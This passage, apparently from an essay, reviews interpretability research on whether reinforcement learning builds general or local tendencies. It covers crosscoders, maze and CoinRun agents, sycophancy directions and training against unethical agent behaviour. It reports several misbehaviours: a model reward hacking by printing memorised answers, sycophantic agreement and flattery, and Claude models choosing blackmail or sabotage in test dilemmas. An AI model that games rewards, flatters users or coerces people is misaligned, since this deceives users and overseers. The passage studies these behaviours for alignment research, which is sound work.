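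## What reinforcement changes in a model that already has the concepts

A game-playing agent that starts from random weights must develop a detector for cheap resources before reward can connect it to anything. Pretraining exposes a language model to many texts about prices, discounts and shortages before reinforcement learning begins. If the model already has a general concept of a bargain, reward in one context may be enough to attach a tendency to that concept, and the tendency would then appear wherever the concept is active.

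In the earlier pathway with two weights, u builds the feature and v connects it to the action. Suppose the pathway has to reach an output of 1 and v starts at 0.01.

| Starting point | u before and after | v after training | Time to reach half the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No concept | 0.01 → 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.6 |
| Concept present | 1 → 1.27 | 0.79 | 0.6 |
| Strong concept | 3 → 3.02 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

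When a concept is already strong, training hardly changes it, and nearly all the learning happens in the link between the concept and action. This favours general tendencies only if the general concept is the strongest one available. A pretrained model also has features for stock-market prose, computing clusters and strategy games, and reward can link any of these to acquiring resources. Under the formula for dividing credit, if training happens in a single context, the shared feature gets 90% of the learned strength when it is three times as strong as the local feature, and 10% when the local feature is three times as strong.

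### Matching the features of two models

Researchers study what reinforcement did to a model by comparing its features before and after. Separately trained sparse autoencoders are poorly suited to this because each numbers its features arbitrarily. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), a preliminary note from Anthropic, introduced a single dictionary of features that covers both versions of the model.

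A crosscoder reads the activity of both models on the same token and turns it into one list of feature strengths, f₁, f₂ and so on. Each feature k has two directions, one for each model, and the crosscoder rebuilds each model's activity from its own set:

base activity ≈ Σ f_k · d_k(base)

tuned activity ≈ Σ f_k · d_k(tuned)

Training minimises the error of both reconstructions plus a penalty, f_k · (|d_k(base)| + |d_k(tuned)|), summed over the features, which keeps the number of active features small. The lengths of the two directions then indicate which model uses the feature. The ratio

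|d_k(tuned)| / (|d_k(base)| + |d_k(tuned)|)

is about 0.5 for a feature that both models use, close to 1 for one that only the tuned model uses, and close to 0 for one that training removed.

The sparsity penalty can make a feature look new in the tuned model when the base model already had it. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) identified two ways this happens. If the base model represents a concept more weakly than the tuned model, the penalty may shrink the base direction to zero even though the concept is there. Or the crosscoder may express the base model's version of the concept through other features, much as a dictionary can split one general feature into several specific ones. They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and checked how well each supposedly new feature could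 explain the base model's activity. By this test, most of the 3,176 features that had seemed to exist only in the chat model were not clearly new. A crosscoder that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features instead of using the penalty largely avoided the problem.

Even a feature that passes may be weak evidence of which concept training added. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that features exclusive to one model tend to be active often and to respond to several unrelated things.

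### The same maths problems, learned in two ways

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of reinforcement with imitation in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*. They trained each of two base models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B, in two ways on the same 47,000 maths problems. Under reinforcement (GRPO), the model wrote its own solutions and earned reward when the final answer was right. Under imitation, it learned to reproduce correct worked solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

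Both methods greatly improved maths scores. On 500 competition problems, the smaller model's score rose from 26.0% to 77.0% with reinforcement and to 68.4% with imitation. The methods differed more on questions unrelated to maths. On school science questions (SciQ), its score rose from 78.5% to 89.5% with reinforcement but fell to 51.8% with imitation. On everyday knowledge questions (CommonsenseQA), reinforcement raised its score from 20.1% to 50.5%, while imitation barely changed it, at 19.6%.

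The larger model gained much less from reinforcement outside maths, with its scores on five general tests changing by between −1.5 and +4.4 points. Imitation lowered its CommonsenseQA score from 77.6% to 30.1%, so reinforcement was better for this model mostly because it did little damage.

Shi and colleagues then fitted crosscoders to the middle layer of the models. Most features had a ratio near 0.5 under both methods. Imitation produced a substantial number of features above 0.8, some close to 1, along with others that existed only in the base model. Reinforcement produced very few at either extreme. A crosscoder fitted to the base, imitation and reinforcement models together showed the same pattern, as did a replication with Llama 3.1 8B.

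The flaws that Minder and colleagues found apply here, because the crosscoders used the same kind of penalty and judged features by the same kind of ratio. Both flaws make features look newer than they are, so the small number of new features under reinforcement is more reliable than the large number under imitation. The imitation runs also used a learning rate 50 times higher, which would tend to change more features with either kind of training.

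Shi and colleagues also followed the features through training by saving each model at five points, fitting a new crosscoder each time, and listing the 50 features most specific to the tuned model. Under imitation, the lists had much in common from early on, while under reinforcement, consecutive lists shared almost nothing until near the end. They conclude that reinforcement keeps changing which features matter most. But they note elsewhere that features from separately trained crosscoders are not directly comparable, and they do not explain how they matched features across the five crosscoders.

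### Features common to every test

The researchers investigated why training on maths improved answers about other subjects, which is the part of the study most relevant to shared representations. For each of the five general tests, they collected the questions that the base model got wrong and the reinforced model got right. They measured every feature at the last token of each question in both models, and kept the features whose average rise was more than a fifth of the largest rise for that test.

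The resulting lists overlapped heavily, by more than 80% between some tests. Fifty features appeared in all five lists for the smaller model and 16 for the larger one. The researchers then set these features to zero in the reinforced model and to a fixed high value in the base model. They also tried both interventions on LogiQA (logical reasoning) and PIQA (everyday physics), which they had not used to choose the features. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

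| Test | 4B model, features off | 4B base model, features amplified | 7B model, features off | 7B base model, features amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | −46.2 | +36.3 | −21.9 | +12.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | −43.9 | +36.0 | −24.4 | +24.4 |
| HeadQA | −21.2 | +21.2 | −23.8 | +14.3 |
| SciQ | −14.0 | +38.0 | −44.4 | +55.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | −33.3 | +33.3 | −20.0 | +40.0 |
| LogiQA | −24.5 | +23.3 | −24.0 | +24.0 |
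| PIQA | −17.6 | +28.2 | −11.8 | +32.9 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that a small set of task-independent features controls generalisation, and that the base model already had the necessary knowledge but did not activate it. If so, reinforcement in one context strengthened a representation used in many contexts, and Turner's argument depends on this.

### Questions chosen by their outcome

The interventions are weaker evidence than the table suggests, because the researchers scored them only on questions selected so that the reinforced model starts at 100% and the base model at 0%. Any disturbance can therefore only lower the reinforced model's score or raise the base model's.

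Most of these tests offer four options, so a base model disturbed enough to answer at random would get about 25% of the selected questions right. Six of the fourteen gains in the table are smaller than 25 points. PIQA has only two options, so guessing would gain 50 points, more than either reported gain. The drops are no stronger as evidence, since a reinforced model that guessed would lose about 75 points on a four-option test. The gains on SciQ are harder to attribute to guessing, particularly the 55.6 points for the larger model, and amplification probably had a more specific effect there.

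Switching off or amplifying the same number of randomly chosen features would have distinguished between the two explanations. The paper reports no such control in the main text or the appendix. It also gives no scores for questions the base model had answered correctly, and amplification may have made the model get some of these wrong.

Some of the selected questions may reflect lucky guesses. On OpenBookQA, a four-option test, the smaller model scored 23.6% before reinforcement and 27.2% after it, both about the 25% expected from guessing. Many of the questions that only one version got right would then provide no evidence about generalisation.

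The overlap between tests could also come from their shared format. All five are multiple-choice, and the researchers measured features at the last token, just before the answer, so features that prepare the model to choose an option would appear in all of them. The smaller base model scored 20.1% on CommonsenseQA, about chance for five options, while the larger one scored 77.6%. The smaller model may have struggled more with the format than with the knowledge, and reinforcement on maths could have helped by improving how it handled the format.

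If the 50 and 16 features passed these checks, the result would show that a tendency can spread from a single training context to others, because training strengthens features the model already uses there. Turner's argument also relies on rewards from many contexts adding up in one circuit, which this experiment cannot detect because training covered only one domain.

### Old skills and new triggers

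Reinforcement might change when a model uses its skills without changing the skills themselves. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested this on nine pairs of models, each with a base model and a "thinking" model trained to reason at length before it answers. Four of the thinking models learned by reinforcement, four by imitating another model, and one by both.

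1. They grouped the sentences in each thinking model's reasoning into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal.
2. For each kind, they trained a steering vector for the base model, a direction that makes it produce that kind of step when added to its activity.
3. They let the base model write the solution and ran the thinking model alongside it.
4. Wherever the two disagreed about the next token, they read the kind of step from the thinking model's activity and added the matching vector to the base model.

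If the thinking model learned only when to use skills the base model already had, this hybrid should do as well as the thinking model. On three sets of maths problems, it closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base and thinking models for those trained by reinforcement, and 11% for those trained by imitation. The reinforcement hybrids needed steering on 5% to 12% of tokens. The model trained by imitation and then reinforcement behaved like the imitation group, at about 20%.

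This study included the kind of control that Shi and colleagues lacked. In two of the reinforcement pairs, the full method closed about 77% of the gap. Picking the kind of step at random reduced this to between 20% and 28%, and replacing the trained vectors with random vectors of the same size made the base model perform worse than it did without steering.

The hybrid still doesn't prove that reinforcement adds no skills. It uses the thinking model at every token, and the researchers trained the steering vectors to reproduce that model's outputs. On the harder maths sets, the hybrid closed only 49% to 60% of the gap for the two largest reinforcement pairs. The remaining gap could come from new skills, or from skills that a single direction per kind of step cannot express.

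If the agent in the running example learned this way, pretraining would have taught it how to recognise a bargain and how to buy, and reward would have taught it when to start the buying routine. The habit would then appear in any situation that triggered the routine. Venhoff and colleagues could not determine how general the triggers were, because they tested only on maths and found that their kinds of step were biased towards it.

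Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, give the clearest example of a model having a concept before that concept is linked to its behaviour. They studied backtracking, where a model stops partway through a solution with a word such as "Wait" and tries something else. The reasoning model they studied was a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1.

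They ran texts written by the thinking model through the base model, averaged the base model's activity 8 to 13 tokens before each backtracking passage, and subtracted its average activity elsewhere. Adding the resulting direction to the thinking model made it backtrack much more often, while adding it to the base model had no such effect. A direction computed from the thinking model itself was similar (cosine 0.74) and worked about as well. Random noise also raised the use of "Wait" somewhat, but much less. The direction had little connection to the output weights for "wait" or "but", so it did not simply make the word more likely.

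Training therefore seems to have connected an existing representation to a new behaviour. But the direction was present in much of the thinking model's ordinary activity and did not reliably predict when it would backtrack, so it is probably one of several inputs to that decision. The result also comes from only one model, which was trained by imitation. Venhoff and colleagues tested the same pair among their nine, and their hybrid closed almost none of that pair's gap (between −5.5% and 1.2%), which suggests that imitation had added much more than a trigger.

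### What carries over may be formatting

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained one sparse autoencoder on activity pooled from a base model and its checkpoints during reinforcement. Each feature therefore kept the same direction throughout, which avoids the problem of matching features between separately trained crosscoders. Their main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained on maths with GRPO.

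Reinforcement substantially changed about ten features, mostly near the output. The largest change in layer 27, the second-to-last layer, was almost five times the largest change in layer 6. The features that grew stronger responded to arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas and the breaks between steps, and those that grew weaker responded to the objects and units in the problem. About 86% of the total strengthening happened in the first 50 of 600 training steps.

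Much of the early gain came from putting answers in the required format. The reward required the right number inside an answer marker, and the base model often computed the number but left out the marker. Du and colleagues therefore scored each model both with and without the marker requirement. With the marker required, adding the strengthened features to the base model raised its score from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as the 17.5% that reinforcement achieved. Adding random directions did not have this effect. Without the requirement, the score rose only from 27.5% to 33.3%, a difference within the margin of error.

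The researchers found the same split when they tested transfer. A model reinforced on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, gained 13 points on a set of harder competition problems under the strict score, but only 3 points when the marker did not matter. Most of what transferred was a way of writing answers. If something similar happened in the study by Shi and colleagues, the features common to five multiple-choice tests might reflect how the model writes answers more than how it reasons.

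Reinforcement also made correct solutions more frequent. Du and colleagues found 29 GSM8K problems that a related base model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but got right after reinforcement. When they sampled the base model's answers at random instead, 23.5% of single attempts were correct, and it solved all 29 problems within 64 attempts. This is expected, because the policy gradient can strengthen only behaviour that the model already tries.

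After another 2,000 training steps at a constant learning rate, the score that ignored the marker rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. A short reinforcement run may therefore understate what months of training at a large developer would change. The models here were also small, at 1.5 billion weights.

Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, measured the connections between a model's layers instead of its features. They estimated how much each connection contributed to the model's predictions while it solved maths problems, in four pairs of models with about 7 billion weights each. In the three pairs that used reinforcement on the model's own attempts, connections generally contributed more after training, and the contributions were less concentrated in a few very strong connections. In one pair the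 average strength rose by about 13%. The effect was weak or inconsistent in the fourth pair, whose training used comparisons between better and worse answers collected in advance.

This need not contradict the small, concentrated change that Du and colleagues found, since many connections can carry the same few features. A tendency that runs through more connections could also be fully shared, like the redundant copies in networks trained with large steps. But the averages don't show which features the stronger connections carry or whether different tasks use the same ones. The "before" models had also already learned from worked examples, so the study measures what reinforcement adds after imitation.

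### Circuits and habits that stayed local

Reinforcement can also depend on features that matter for only one kind of task. Du and colleagues identified a small set of features tied to arithmetic. Switching them off in the reinforced model lowered its GSM8K score from 35.8% to 24.2%, while switching off a set of formatting features or random sets of the same size had almost no effect. The arithmetic features were also active when the model worked on logic puzzles, but switching them off left its answers essentially unchanged.

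Overlap in activity, such as the 80% that Shi and colleagues report, is therefore weak evidence of a shared circuit until an ablation shows an effect in each context. Forcing the arithmetic set of features on in the base model also failed to reproduce the gain from reinforcement, adding 6 points compared with about 34. These features stayed active throughout a solution in the reinforced model but gradually faded in the base model.

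Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, looked for attention heads that became important during training on maths. By their count, imitation steadily added heads that stayed important, about half of them within the first 100 steps. Reinforcement with GRPO added few, and the set kept changing as the reward rose and fell. The base model already has these heads, with different weights, so they are new only to the circuit the researchers trace.

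Park and colleagues report that heads which help on one test can hurt on another. They identified the heads that became important after 100 steps of reinforcement on GSM8K, then halved those heads' output in the base model. The score on AIME 2024, a hard competition, fell from 13.3% to 3.3%, while the score on another maths test rose from 56% to 63%. Noise is a likely explanation for this apparent specialisation. The AIME has 30 questions, so the fall amounts to three of them, and raising the heads' output by 30% also improved the score on the other test, to 60%.

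One of Du and colleagues' longer runs accidentally produced a clearer case of a local habit. The model's solutions to its training problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9 while the reward stayed high, because the model had learned to print only the answer in the marker. It still wrote solutions of normal length on GSM8K and on a separate set of competition problems. The researchers describe this as a form of reward hacking confined to the training problems. The model had probably memorised many of the answers, and printing an answer straight away works only on problems it recognises.

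The two habits are comparable because both came from reinforcement on maths in models of the same family. Putting the answer in a marker was rewarded on every problem, and models came to do it on any maths question, including ones they had not seen. Skipping the working was rewarded only when the model recognised the problem, and the habit stayed tied to a feature of those particular problems. A tendency to acquire resources could follow either pattern in a pretrained model, depending on whether acquiring was rewarded whenever something was cheap or only in situations that the model could recognise individually.

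## Rewarded tendencies seen from inside: game agents and language models

Rewarding correct maths answers can link a habit to features that a pretrained model already has, but solving equations is not much like acquiring resources. Systems that pursue a target in a game, or that tend to agree with people, are closer comparisons. Researchers have looked inside several of them for the circuits behind these tendencies.

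### Eleven channels for one piece of cheese

Langosco and colleagues, whose agent went on collecting useless keys, also trained an agent to find cheese in computer-generated mazes. The agent, shown as a mouse, receives a small picture of the maze, moves one square at a time and earns a reward when it reaches the cheese. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five area of squares in the maze's top-right corner. When the experimenters later put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes walked past it towards the corner.

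In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined this network under Turner's supervision. It has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers, which apply small filters across the whole picture. Each filter produces a channel, a map of where its pattern occurs. About halfway through the network there are 128 channels of 256 numbers each. The researchers inspected them by eye and found 11 that track the cheese, with high values that follow its location.

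They then replaced the activity of these 11 channels with activity recorded in a different maze. The swap changed the mouse's most likely move at a fork in 11% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in different places. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not only, through the location of the cheese.

A much smaller edit also worked. When the researchers set a single number in one of the channels to a high value, the mouse often ignored the real cheese and headed for the matching spot in the maze. They scored such edits by the average probability of the steps leading to the chosen square. In 13 by 13 mazes, the score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting actual cheese on the square worked better still, so the network must contain other cheese-tracking circuits that they had not found.

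The 11 channels are redundant copies, because they track the cheese across mazes with different layouts, and editing one redirects the mouse in many mazes. Editing all 11 has only a slightly larger effect, which also fits, since the extra channels carry the same information.

But the mazes all belong to one game, so the experiment can't show whether reward from several contexts would build one circuit. Some of the generality also comes from the network's design. A convolutional layer applies the same filters everywhere in the image, so a cheese detector trained in the top-right corner also works in the bottom-left. Convolution doesn't give this help to an agent that has to recognise cheap goods, idle processors and undefended mines.

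Another game-playing network contains redundancy too. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied an agent that plays CoinRun, a game about reaching a coin while dodging enemies and buzzsaws. They edited the network's weights by hand so that it could not use a feature that detects buzzsaws. The share of levels lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other losses barely changed. But when they left the weights unedited and made the buzzsaws invisible, the agent lost 32.20% of levels to them, so the edited agent could still detect many buzzsaws in some other way.

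*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) lists four channels for planned downward moves, spread over three layers, and three for leftward moves in a network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The paper separates long-term channels from the others, so some of these may do slightly different jobs. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) points out a practical consequence of such arrangements. If one system can contain several algorithms for pursuing cheese, a probe of its internal activity may not reliably detect the goal.

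### From tracking the cheese to going there

One reader of the maze work asked why the channels should count as part of a motivation, when they might only encode where the cheese is. Similarly, a model could have a shared concept of cheap resources without a shared tendency to acquire them. Editing the channels did influence where the mouse went. But the mouse sometimes ignored an edited location, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese, so the channels' effect on its movement depends on other conditions.

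To find out when the mouse goes to the cheese, Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes with a fork where one path leads to the cheese and another to the corner. They predicted the mouse's choice with 82.4% accuracy from the distance between the cheese and the corner, the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. Always guessing that the mouse would reach the cheese was 71.4% accurate. Straight-line distance mattered even after they accounted for the number of steps, so when two cheeses are the same number of steps away, the one closer in a straight line attracts the mouse more. Networks trained with larger or smaller cheese areas mostly behaved the same way.

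The two tendencies also respond to separate edits. The researchers computed a "cheese vector", the change in the network's activity when cheese is present. Subtracting it made the mouse much less likely to choose the cheese. Adding a similar vector for the corner drew the mouse towards the corner, and making both edits at once produced both effects. However, adding the cheese vector did not increase cheese-seeking, and subtracting the corner vector did not reduce corner-seeking.

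The division of credit explains how both tendencies could form. On every rewarded run, the cheese was in or near the corner, so features for the corner and for the cheese both gained strength. Before seeing the tests, Turner predicted that the mouse would tend to go to the corner and look for cheese once there. Members of his group sketched a single rule that might produce similar choices. Under this rule, the mouse gains value from being near the corner and a fixed amount for reaching the cheese, and it discounts later gains. They doubted that the rule would fit the data closely.

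*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* traces part of the mistake to the last convolutional layer, where some channels push the mouse in a particular direction. Channel 121 pushes it up when the channel's total activity is high. In mazes like those in training, a high total almost always meant that the path to the cheese led up. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went up about 95% of the time when the total was high, but it usually missed the cheese. Setting the channel to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner raised the mouse's success rate from 40% to 52%.

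The maze network can thus detect cheese anywhere, but its path from detection to movement formed while the cheese was always in one area. An agent could have the same structure for resources. It would detect the charity's half-price processors, but whether it bought them would depend on how much the situation resembled its training.

### How much variety a clean feature needs

Hilton and colleagues could easily interpret features in only one layer of the CoinRun network, the third of five convolutional layers. That layer detects objects, and the game randomises the arrangement of objects when it generates a level. To explain this match, they proposed a "diversity hypothesis" that interpretable features tend to form at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training data vary enough at that level. When the data vary little, a network can earn full reward by memorising, so training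 does not push it towards features that generalise.

To test this, they chose seven different numbers of training levels and trained two agents for each. Two researchers then independently judged how many of each agent's features made sense, for instance by focusing consistently on one kind of object. The table gives averages over both agents and, for the features, both judges.

| Levels in training | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
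|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

All the agents completed more than 99% of the levels they had trained on. An agent trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how much time was left in each level, and its features focused on irrelevant background objects.

The judgements were noisy. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one judge called 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The judges could also sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven". The table also shows that agents can generalise well even when most of their features look uninterpretable, as agents trained on 3,000 levels did when they completed 90% of new ones. A network can generalise through a mixture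 of partial rules, as language models do in arithmetic, so uninterpretable features are weak evidence that a skill is local.

The phrase "at that level" matters for the agent with three jobs. CoinRun has only a handful of visual patterns, and the early layers of the network seem to hold mostly memorised colour combinations. Three kinds of resource may likewise be too few for the agent to need a feature that covers all three games. It might instead learn what a bargain looks like in each one.

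Varied training can also help an agent separate two cues that would otherwise always occur together. Langosco and colleagues trained a CoinRun agent with the coin always at the far right of the level, and it learned to run to the end of the level whether or not the coin was there. When they placed the coin at random in a larger share of the training levels, agents made this mistake less often. Similarly, an agent trained only on useful bargains would have no way to learn the difference between "cheap" and "useful for the task".

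A pretrained model may need less variety because it starts with general features. *Witness* (2026) describes reinforcement on puzzle games with fixed sets of levels. In one game, the average number of completed levels rose from 1.2 to 6.4 after ten training steps, though another game showed no gain at that point. The gains carried over to new boards with the same rules. The researchers concluded that they could focus on varying the rules and leave the levels fixed.

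### Agents with several targets

The maze mouse had one official target, but *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* describes a smaller network that plays Heist, a maze game with four. The agent must collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open the locks in front of a gem. The researcher put each target in turn at the same spot in a T-shaped maze and compared the network's activity.

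In the later convolutional layers, the same channels responded to all four targets, but with different strengths. As the agent moved, their activity rose and fell in almost the same way for each target, with average correlations of 0.956 in the third layer and 0.931 in the fourth. In the first layer, by contrast, five channels each detected blue keys with over 90% accuracy, five others detected red keys, and three detected the gem. The shared channels in the later layers resemble the features that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares across languages in its middle layers.

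The strength of the activity helps determine the target. In a maze with no locks, the agent went for the blue key first 93% of the time. When the researcher added the same positive number to every channel in the fourth layer, it went for the green key up to 94% of the time. Adding a negative number sent it to the red key up to 52% of the time. When the researcher set the activity for one region of the maze to zero, the agent avoided that region regardless of which target was there. Changing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to do this every time.

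A general tendency to collect things could use shared channels like these, and reward for one target would then change behaviour towards the others. This agrees with Jarvis and colleagues' finding that networks reuse pathways more as the number of contexts grows. But the four targets belong to one game, most results come from a single saved version of one small network, and the added numbers pushed its activity outside the normal range.

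*Searching for Goals* is closer to the question about resources. It studies an agent with about 5 million weights that plays Craftax, a game similar to Minecraft that rewards achievements such as gathering materials, making tools and fighting monsters. The researcher first trained probes to read the agent's current goal from its internal activity. These probes did no better than probes that read the goal directly from the game's observations, and adding their directions to the agent's activity did not change what it pursued.

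The researcher then looked in the weights instead:

1. Take the trained agent and train it further with a different reward, for example one that pays only for killing cows, while penalising large changes to the weights.
2. Find the weights that changed most.
3. Copy only those weights into the original agent, and measure how well it now earns the new reward.

Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights, at most 1% of the total, from the further-trained agent into the original was enough to make the two match. The researcher found different sets of weights for different goals, and no common set that could direct the agent to an arbitrary goal. He suggests that each goal works like a reflex that activates under certain conditions, similar to Turner's description of shards, but he calls the evidence inconclusive.

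This looks like a case of context-specific copies, but the method cannot establish it. The method penalizes weight changes, so it would probably find small sets of changed weights whatever the agent's structure. Separate sets also do not rule out a shared circuit, as the transfer between tasks in Zhu and colleagues' experiments suggested. Craftax rewards each achievement only the first time, so the agent had little reason to learn to accumulate resources in general.

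### Agreement and praise in language models

Turner's own example of a tendency rewarded in many situations is sycophancy. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, tested whether it is one tendency inside a model. They separated three behaviours:

- agreeing with a false claim, as when a user says that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model repeats it
- agreeing with a true claim
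- praising the user, for example by calling them brilliant

They used nine datasets of simple sums and facts, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly when nobody suggested an answer. A model that agrees that 18 − 12 is 5 therefore does so despite evidence that it can work out the right answer. For each behaviour and layer, they computed a direction:

direction = average activity with the behaviour − average activity without it

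They then found the component of each direction that was most consistent across the nine datasets, and measured the cosine between these components for different behaviours. In layers 2 to 10 of their main model, Qwen3-30B, agreement with true claims and agreement with false claims had a cosine of about 0.99, so the model represented agreement without separating the two. The cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25 and rose somewhat after layer 30. The cosine between praise and either kind of agreement stayed below 0.2 in every layer. Four other models, with between 4 and 70 billion weights, showed the same pattern.

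Adding one of these directions to the model's activity mostly changed only the matching behaviour. This is less informative for the two kinds of agreement, because a single control for agreement would have given similar results. The unsteered model already agreed with all the true claims and almost none of the false ones, so increasing agreement would mainly affect the false claims and decreasing it would mainly affect the true ones. The effects also remained after the researchers removed from each direction the part it shared with the others, which is stronger evidence that the behaviours are separate. The researchers also found the behaviours separable in harder tests, including long conversations in which the pressure to agree was only implied.

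These findings separate kinds of behaviour but provide less evidence about contexts. Each behaviour had a direction that held across sums, translations and facts about cities, which suggests some sharing between subjects. But all nine datasets consist of short claims with definite answers, so they do not show whether a model uses the same circuit to flatter people about their poems and their politics.

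Two kinds of agreement that look the same in the output differ inside the model, which is encouraging for Turner's proposal to train on signals from a network's internal activity. An equivalent signal for resources would distinguish acquiring what the task needs from acquiring more. However, the direction for false agreement may partly represent that the claim is false, rather than why the model agrees.

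Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divided sycophantic agreement further, into agreeing to keep the peace, to win approval and to avoid conflict. They gave a version of Google's Gemma 2 a system prompt for each mode, plus a neutral one, and tested it on the same 948 social situations under all four. A second language model that read only the answers identified the mode 57.8% of the time. From layer 14 onwards, simple classifiers that read Gemma's internal activity identified it every time. The prompts alone might explain some of that accuracy, but classifiers still reached 96.7% without them, when the pressure came from the situation.

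The modes shared a strong common direction and differed only in weaker ones. Adding a mode's main directions to the activity of a neutral run reproduced 98% of the change in behaviour for approval-seeking, 86% for peace-keeping and 40% for conflict avoidance. Removing those directions from a sycophantic run changed the output by less than 7%, so the network must also carry the tendency elsewhere. The summary mentions distinct attention circuits, but the detailed results describe mostly shared attention heads, with specialised heads only for peace-keeping.

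In both studies, the researchers examined finished chat models and did not trace these directions to a reward, so the directions could have come from any stage of training. Turner's argument would lead us to expect a general direction for sycophancy with smaller additions for each mode, but pretraining on human conversations could also produce this pattern.

Behaviour varies a great deal with context. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) measured how often models praise users more than the quality of their contribution and their expected ability justify. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 41.9% of answers about moral reasoning, 1.3% about economics and 0.3% about chemistry. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 53.9% on moral reasoning. Either one general tendency that depends on context or several separate habits could produce the differences between subjects. The tasks also differ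 in form, and a long moral argument offers more to praise than a right or wrong answer to an economics question.

### How far a trained tendency spreads

In Soligo's experiments, training on bad medical advice made a model harmful in general, which might suggest that language models usually learn the broad version of a tendency. Anthropic's attempts to train good behaviour into its Claude models have had less consistent results.

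Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, used fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent can reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of examples and measured how often it then behaved badly.

| Training data | Rate of bad behaviour |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of similar dilemmas, with the AI behaving well | 15% |
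| Similar dilemmas, with the AI also explaining its ethical reasons | 3% |
| 85 million tokens of the same kind | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | about 1% |

The AI in the advice data had no goal to pursue and nobody to blackmail, yet training on this data worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that closely resembled the test. It also produced the best overall result on a separate, broader audit of the model's behaviour, while training on dilemmas like the test's did not improve the audit results. The quality of the reasoning mattered a good deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave, the rate was 19%.

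One explanation is how training divides credit. Examples that resemble the test contain many cues specific to that kind of story, and training can attach good behaviour to those cues. Ethical reasoning probably activates general concepts that the model learned in pretraining and that are also active in other situations. Kutasov and colleagues did not look inside the model to test this. Most of their experiments used supervised training, but they report similar effects from reinforcement on the same prompts.

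When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of its reinforcement for harmless behaviour took place in ordinary chats, where the model had no tools to act with. The researchers later added tool definitions to those training environments and varied the system prompts more. The users' requests stayed the same, and the tools were of no use in answering them, but these changes substantially reduced bad behaviour in the dilemmas, where the model does act through tools. The original reward had apparently strengthened good behaviour partly in a way specific to situations that looked like chats.

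Earlier training can also determine which tendency spreads. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about the models' intended values before fine-tuning them. Models given the same fine-tuning then adopted different values in new situations, depending on the documents. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and that improvements of this kind persisted through later reinforcement.

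Such successes may be exceptions. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This complicates Turner's argument, because if rewarded tendencies often stay narrow, a general drive for power is less likely to form by accident, but so is a general restraint that would hold it back.

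### Features for power and resources

In 2024, Anthropic researchers reported using a sparse autoencoder to find features in Claude 3 Sonnet that respond to text about lying, power-seeking and "treacherous turns", in which an AI cooperates until it is strong enough to stop. They cautioned that a model can represent lying without lying, and the same holds for power-seeking. A model trained on histories, business news and science fiction would need such concepts whether or not it had been rewarded for seeking power.

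None of these experiments on game agents or language models shows that reward from several contexts strengthened one feature for resources or power. The Craftax agent earned reward for gathering materials, but the researcher found no general representation of that goal. Shi and colleagues' training may have strengthened features that their models use on many tests, but the reward came only from maths.

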